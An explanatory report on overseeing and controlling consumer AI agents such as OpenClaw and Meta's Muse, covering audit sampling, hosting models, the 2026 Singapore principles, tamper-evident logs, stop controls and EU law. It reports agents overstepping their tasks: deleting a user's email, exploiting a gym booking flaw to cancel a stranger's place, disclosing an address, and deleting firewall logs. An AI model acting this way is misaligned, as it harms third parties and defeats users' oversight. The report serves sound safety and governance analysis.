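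Nobody can see the activity of all OpenClaw agents. The model provider sees the text that agents send to its models, the skill store sees downloads, and the mail service sees requests to its accounts. Each could notice a sudden jump, such as ten times the usual number of deletions or the same odd message from thousands of agents. To trace the jump to a skill, they would probably have to compare records, which contain their customers' private information.

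### How many actions an audit must check

An operator can also estimate the rate of harmful actions by checking a random sample. Suppose auditors check *n* actions and find no harm. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. With 95% confidence, the auditors can therefore say that the rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. A clean sample of 300 actions rules out rates above 1%. To rule out a rate above one in a million, they need

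3 ÷ 0.000001 = 3,000,000 clean checks

At 30 seconds per check, this would take 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person. A reviewer model could do most of the checking. With the error rates used earlier, a 10% miss rate and a 0.5% false alarm rate, the sample would have to grow to about 3.3 million actions. People would then need around 140 hours to examine the roughly 17,000 that were flagged. But if the reviewer never recognized one type of harm, it would miss that harm in a sample of any size.

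Three million actions is less than 1% of the daily total for the provider with 400 million actions a day. An OpenClaw owner whose agent takes 40 actions a day would need about 205 years to reach three million, so owners would have to pool their records or rely on someone else's audit.

Auditors can save work by sampling where harm is likely. If all harmful actions fell within the 7.2% that need review, as in the earlier Codex example, a clean sample of 216,000 from that group would support the same conclusion. This assumes the other 92.8% are harmless, so auditors should still check some of those too.

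A clean audit can also go out of date quickly, because a new model or a changed skill can raise the rate of problems soon after the agents are sampled. And it doesn't rule out a shared flaw that nothing triggered during the sampling.

### Central hosting and self-hosting

The fix for OpenClaw's stop phrases arrived within about a day of the incident, roughly as fast as Meta's fix for its Mac app. But a company that hosts agents can install a fix for everyone, while each OpenClaw owner has to install the new version, and some will do so months later or not at all.

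| | A company hosts the agents | Owners host their own |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | The company can update all agents at once | Each owner has to update |
| Monitoring | The company can compare millions of agents | Each owner sees one agent |
| Emergency stop | The company can halt every agent | No one can halt them all |
| A break-in | One flaw may expose every user | An attacker has to reach each machine, unless a shared skill or update does it |
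| Privacy | The company holds mail, files and credentials | These can stay at home, apart from what goes to the model |
| Dependence | The company can change the rules or close the service | The owner can keep or alter the program |

Central hosting does not guarantee control over the agents. Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, writes that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents won't swarm. A host that keeps everyone's data in one place also has a lot to get right. Meta's engineers, for example, rushed to fix flaws in Muse's virtual machines around the launch.

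Self-hosting gives the most privacy to people who can run a secure computer, but most people can't. An owner who leaves the gateway open to the internet may have less privacy than a Muse user. OpenClaw's documentation explains how to separate the trusted gateway from the part that runs commands, so that a deceived agent cannot easily reach the credentials. This takes some skill, so the owners who most need the separation are probably the least likely to set it up.

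Organizations can take on that work for their staff. The United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* describes how one of the university's centers hosts OpenClaw centrally. Each user gets a workspace with an isolated browser, so a malicious site does not reach the user's machine. The system stores users' keys and never displays them again, and a safety layer of two agents is meant to keep injected text from reaching the keys.

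In November 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it runs persistent agents like OpenClaw internally. The company combines Codex's sandbox and Auto-review with trusted control services, separate identities for agents, and records that let staff follow what the agents do. A separate identity lets a company cut off one agent without locking out the employee it works for. Yue's phone gave her no comparable way to cut off her agent.

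OpenAI has agreed to buy Ona, a company that makes cloud workspaces for agents. According to OpenAI, Ona's approach lets agents run inside a customer's own cloud, where the customer controls data, credentials and logs, while OpenAI supplies the model and coordinates the work. This division of work suits a company with its own security staff. A household would need someone else to provide the same service, and would have to trust that provider with its mail.

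## The Singapore principles of 2026 and the law

An agent usually depends on several parties. One company trains the model, another may write the harness, a third may rent out the computer, and the user decides which accounts to connect. In July 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries proposed how these parties should divide the work of keeping agents safe. Their proposal accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from a conference Singapore organized in May.

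Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include academics, staff of government safety institutes, and employees of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The group also includes Summer Yue of Meta, whose OpenClaw agent began deleting her email. They reviewed published research, developers' documentation, and rules and standards from several countries.

### Ten principles

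| Principle | Hazard | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent has or gains more access than its task needs | Permissions for one task at a time |
| Traceable identity | Nobody can tell which agent acted, or for whom | A unique identifier for each agent |
| Auditability | Nobody can reconstruct what the agent did | Logs that reveal tampering |
| Validated deployment | Developers release an agent without knowing how it fails | Release in stages, with criteria for each |
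| Adversarial resilience | Attackers deceive the agent or corrupt its tools | Testers who try to break it |
| Multi-agent stability | Errors spread and grow as agents interact | Tests of many agents together |
| Runtime assurance | The agent's behavior drifts after its release | Monitoring that does not rely on the agent's own reports |
| Interruptibility | Nobody can stop or reverse a harmful action | A stop control the agent cannot reach |
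| Legibility | People cannot understand why the agent acted | Clear summaries of its plans and choices |
| Human oversight | The agent takes a serious step without meaningful review | Approval at set points |

Bengio and colleagues find the strongest agreement on the first three principles, which apply mainly while developers are designing an agent. Security engineers have long used versions of them, and compatible tools exist. Multi-agent stability is among the newest principles. Much of the work on it, and on attacks through an agent's tools and suppliers, is still research. Many governments already ask for legibility, but methods for explaining a single output don't work well for a long chain of actions.

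The group judges a practice's maturity largely by how many companies and governments have adopted or recommended it. This is good evidence that the practice is feasible, but little evidence of how much harm it prevents. Bengio and colleagues themselves call their findings exploratory.

### Who has to do what

One case shows how the duties divide. An agent canceled a stranger's place on a gym's waiting list. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that an Australian named Andrew had only asked the agent, OpenClaw running on Anthropic's Claude, to book him into a popular morning class. The agent also found a flaw in the gym's software that let it reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, adds that the agent could not reverse the cancellation.

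| Party | Main duties | In the gym incident |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Test the model against attacks, describe its capabilities and announce major changes | Anthropic |
| Agent developer | Build the permission checks, logs, explanations, stop controls and approval points | The OpenClaw project |
| Deployer, who puts the agent to use | Adapt these controls to the particular use and decide when to step in | Andrew |
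| Cloud platform | Run agents in isolated environments and tie their credentials to those environments | Possibly nobody, since many owners use their own computers |

Some duties are shared. For example, whoever coordinates a group of agents has to keep their logs consistent.

A household that runs OpenClaw takes on all the deployer's duties, including protecting logs from tampering. Meta supplies the models, harness and cloud computers for Muse, so nearly all the duties fall to Meta. But Muse users still make some of the deployer's decisions, as Matt Robb did when he chose "Allow Always".

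The directorate also gives some duties to businesses like the gym, which is not one of the four parties. It advises organizations that run online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly. If the gym's system had accepted cancellations only from the customer concerned, the agent probably could not have removed a stranger.

### Logs and explanations

Auditability requires a log of every tool call, with its details and result, and where possible the plans the agent considered and rejected. For the message that gave away Robb's address, an entry might look like this in simplified form:

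```
action:      send message to buyer
content:     pickup address
permission:  "Allow Always" for Marketplace replies
asked user:  no
result:      delivered
```

Robb and Meta would have learned immediately from this entry why Muse had not asked him, but not whether that permission should cover addresses.

A log is good evidence only if nobody can secretly change it. Bengio and colleagues cite a framework from IBM that links log entries cryptographically. In a common version, software computes a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the hash before it. If someone alters the third entry, its hash no longer matches the one used to compute the fourth entry's hash. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so somebody else must keep a copy of the latest hash.

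The agent should not be able to edit its log either. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of an agent that installs updates on a company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The directorate recommends giving agents no write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete them.

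An agent that takes 40 actions a day produces 14,600 log entries a year, many of them repetitive. Programs can search them for anomalies, but a user needs a shorter list of the actions that mattered. A full log also collects private messages and other sensitive information in one place, so it needs its own protection.

Legibility means that people can understand the record. Bengio and colleagues describe a proposal to combine a summary of the agent's plan, the inputs and results of its tools, and a note on whether it followed the rules. Research at Anthropic has found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached a decision, so the tool records are important. A coalition of Chinese developers has promised to flag critical operations to users as they happen, which is more useful to most people than a log they would have to open themselves.

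### Stopping an agent and approving its actions

Interruptibility means that people can pause, redirect or stop an agent and reverse its actions, and that the agent cannot interfere. A Singapore government agency applied this idea to OpenClaw and recommended a stop control that runs separately from the agent. Yue had no such control. Under IBM's framework, an operator restricts an agent in stages, first slowing its tool calls, then cutting off sensitive resources, and shutting it down only in critical cases.

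Google Cloud suggests grouping an agent's actions so that a user can undo them together. But an agent can undo an action only if the service where it acted allows it. Andrew's agent could remove the gym customer but could not put them back, so the safeguard had to come before the removal.

The principle of human oversight allows an agent to take some actions without approval. Singapore's framework calls for approval when the stakes are high, when an action is irreversible, when the agent behaves unusually, and when the user has set a boundary. People can also oversee an agent by watching it work or reviewing its actions in batches. OpenAI's Operator, for example, had a "watch mode" that required users to supervise it actively on sensitive sites such as email.

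Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approval fatigue is already weakening these controls. They cite researchers at Google DeepMind who expect attackers to exploit it, either by wearing users down with requests or by giving a dangerous action a harmless-looking summary.

The principles also favor giving agents more freedom as they prove reliable. This is reasonable, but a good record justifies more freedom only for similar work, as Yue found when she moved her agent from a test inbox to her real one.

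### Guidance from Singapore, the Five Eyes and China

The ten principles are not binding, and neither is most official guidance on agents. Singapore announced its framework on January 22, 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary but that organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. According to Fintech News Singapore, the agency behind the framework warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before.

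The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, published their joint guidance on May 1. The guidance, which contains the firewall example, is stricter than Singapore's framework. It advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Muse and dots are hard to reconcile with this advice, since few people would call a whole mailbox or a bank account non-sensitive.

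The agencies also say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. OpenAI's rule that every purchase by a dot needs approval fits this advice, but letting an agent's model determine which actions are important enough to need approval does not.

China's internet regulator issued a guide to agents on May 8. Bengio and colleagues report that the guide calls for a central registration platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. A Chinese standards committee is developing identity codes for agents to go with the platform. Registration would help a shop or a victim find out who made an agent. Like a signed web request, it would not show what the user had authorized, and it would be hard to apply to the many private copies of OpenClaw.

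### Whether the EU's high-risk rules cover consumer agents

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. These systems must log events automatically (Article 12), be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output (Article 13), and allow people to oversee, override and stop them (Article 14). According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, these duties were postponed and now begin on December 2, 2027 for uses in eight sensitive areas, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

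The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act* explains that the general definitions cover them, so the high-risk duties apply to an agent only if it qualifies as high-risk. The Act already prohibits harmful manipulation, and since August 2, 2026 it has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI. If Muse had written "Yep I'm here!" to a buyer in the EU, Meta would probably have had to make sure the buyer knew that an AI had written it.

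Selling a keyboard is not a high-risk use of an agent, but ranking job applicants for a café owner is, because it falls under hiring. A general-purpose agent can do both. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

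On this reading, a consumer agent that its provider advertises for almost any task would probably be high-risk. The provider could avoid this by clearly and consistently excluding hiring, credit decisions and the other listed uses. Adding an approval button would not help, because human involvement does not remove high-risk status, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

The answer is not final. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the guidelines are a draft with no timetable for adoption and will not be binding even when finished. Providers classify their own systems, national authorities supervise them, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

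### What Article 14 would require of a user who approves everything

Under Article 14, a provider must enable the people who oversee a system to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The evidence suggests that a notice does little, although it might satisfy the literal wording. In the experiment by Li, Dai and colleagues, fewer than one in ten people who saw only a disclaimer noticed that someone had tampered with their agent. Users of Claude Code approve nearly every prompt, and knowing about automation bias would not necessarily make them read more carefully.

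In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find nothing in the Act's history to explain why it names only this bias. They also argue that the causes of automation bias do not match the way the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. In a consumer agent, for example, the provider decides the number and appearance of prompts, but a user's haste or inexperience also contributes to the bias.

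A better reading starts from the article's purpose, which is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider would then have to show that oversight catches errors. It could plant harmful requests among ordinary ones, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, and count how many people refuse them. Suppose a regulator wanted 95% confidence that users catch at least 90% of harmful requests. If users really caught only 90%, the chance that 29 of them, each facing one planted request, would all refuse is

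0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%

So 29 refusals in a row would be enough. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the time, so the chance of even two refusals in a row would have been about 2%. The test would also have to come after weeks of ordinary use, because people are most alert when a product is new.

If users failed such a test, the provider would have to rely less on them. It could block the most dangerous actions, delay irreversible ones, and have trained staff examine samples and suspend faulty agents. It is unclear whether oversight by the provider's staff would satisfy Article 14. The Act calls for deployers to assign oversight to competent people, and AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* explains that a company using an agent is normally its deployer. But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, nonprofessional purposes. If someone at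 home uses an agent to sell a keyboard, there may be no deployer with a duty to oversee it.

### The dispute over responsibility

Critics argue that providers use warnings and settings to shift responsibility to users. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* examines OpenAI's claim that "you're always in control" of its ChatGPT agent. The campaign group objects that OpenAI leaves users to weigh the risks of each piece of information they share. It also points out that OpenAI trains its models on consumers' data by default, and argues that this should require users to opt in.

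Providers answer that users choose what to connect and which rules to set. OpenAI told users that they could limit the agent's access, delete browsing data and log out of sites, and that the agent would ask before taking consequential actions. Meta similarly defended Muse by saying that the agent had followed the permissions Robb gave it.

The providers are partly right, since only Robb knew which buyers he would accept. But a person's choice is a good reason to hold them responsible only if they could foresee what they were agreeing to. Meta wrote the prompt, chose what "Allow Always" would cover and could see how other users understood it, so it was in a much better position than Robb to discover that the permission was too broad.

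Neither side's argument offers much protection to third parties. Privacy International asks what happens to the data of a user's family or employer. Robb's buyer and the gym customer had no settings to change. Bengio and colleagues concede that following all ten principles would not rule out harm to people who have nothing to do with an agent.

After the gym incident, the Australian Signals Directorate advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Andrew could reasonably have thought booking a gym class was such a task. The directorate also recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when the agent deals with other people or outside services. That recommendation would have covered his request, but it also covers most errands people give to agents.

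No reported ruling has settled who must compensate a third party harmed by a consumer agent. The EU's high-risk duties do not yet apply, and the appeals court that ruled for Perplexity did not decide whether the company was liable under laws other than the hacking laws. In the nearest precedent, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Air Canada both ran the chatbot and spoke through it, but a court considering the keyboard sale would have to decide whether Muse was acting for Robb, whose name it used, or for Meta, which built and ran it.
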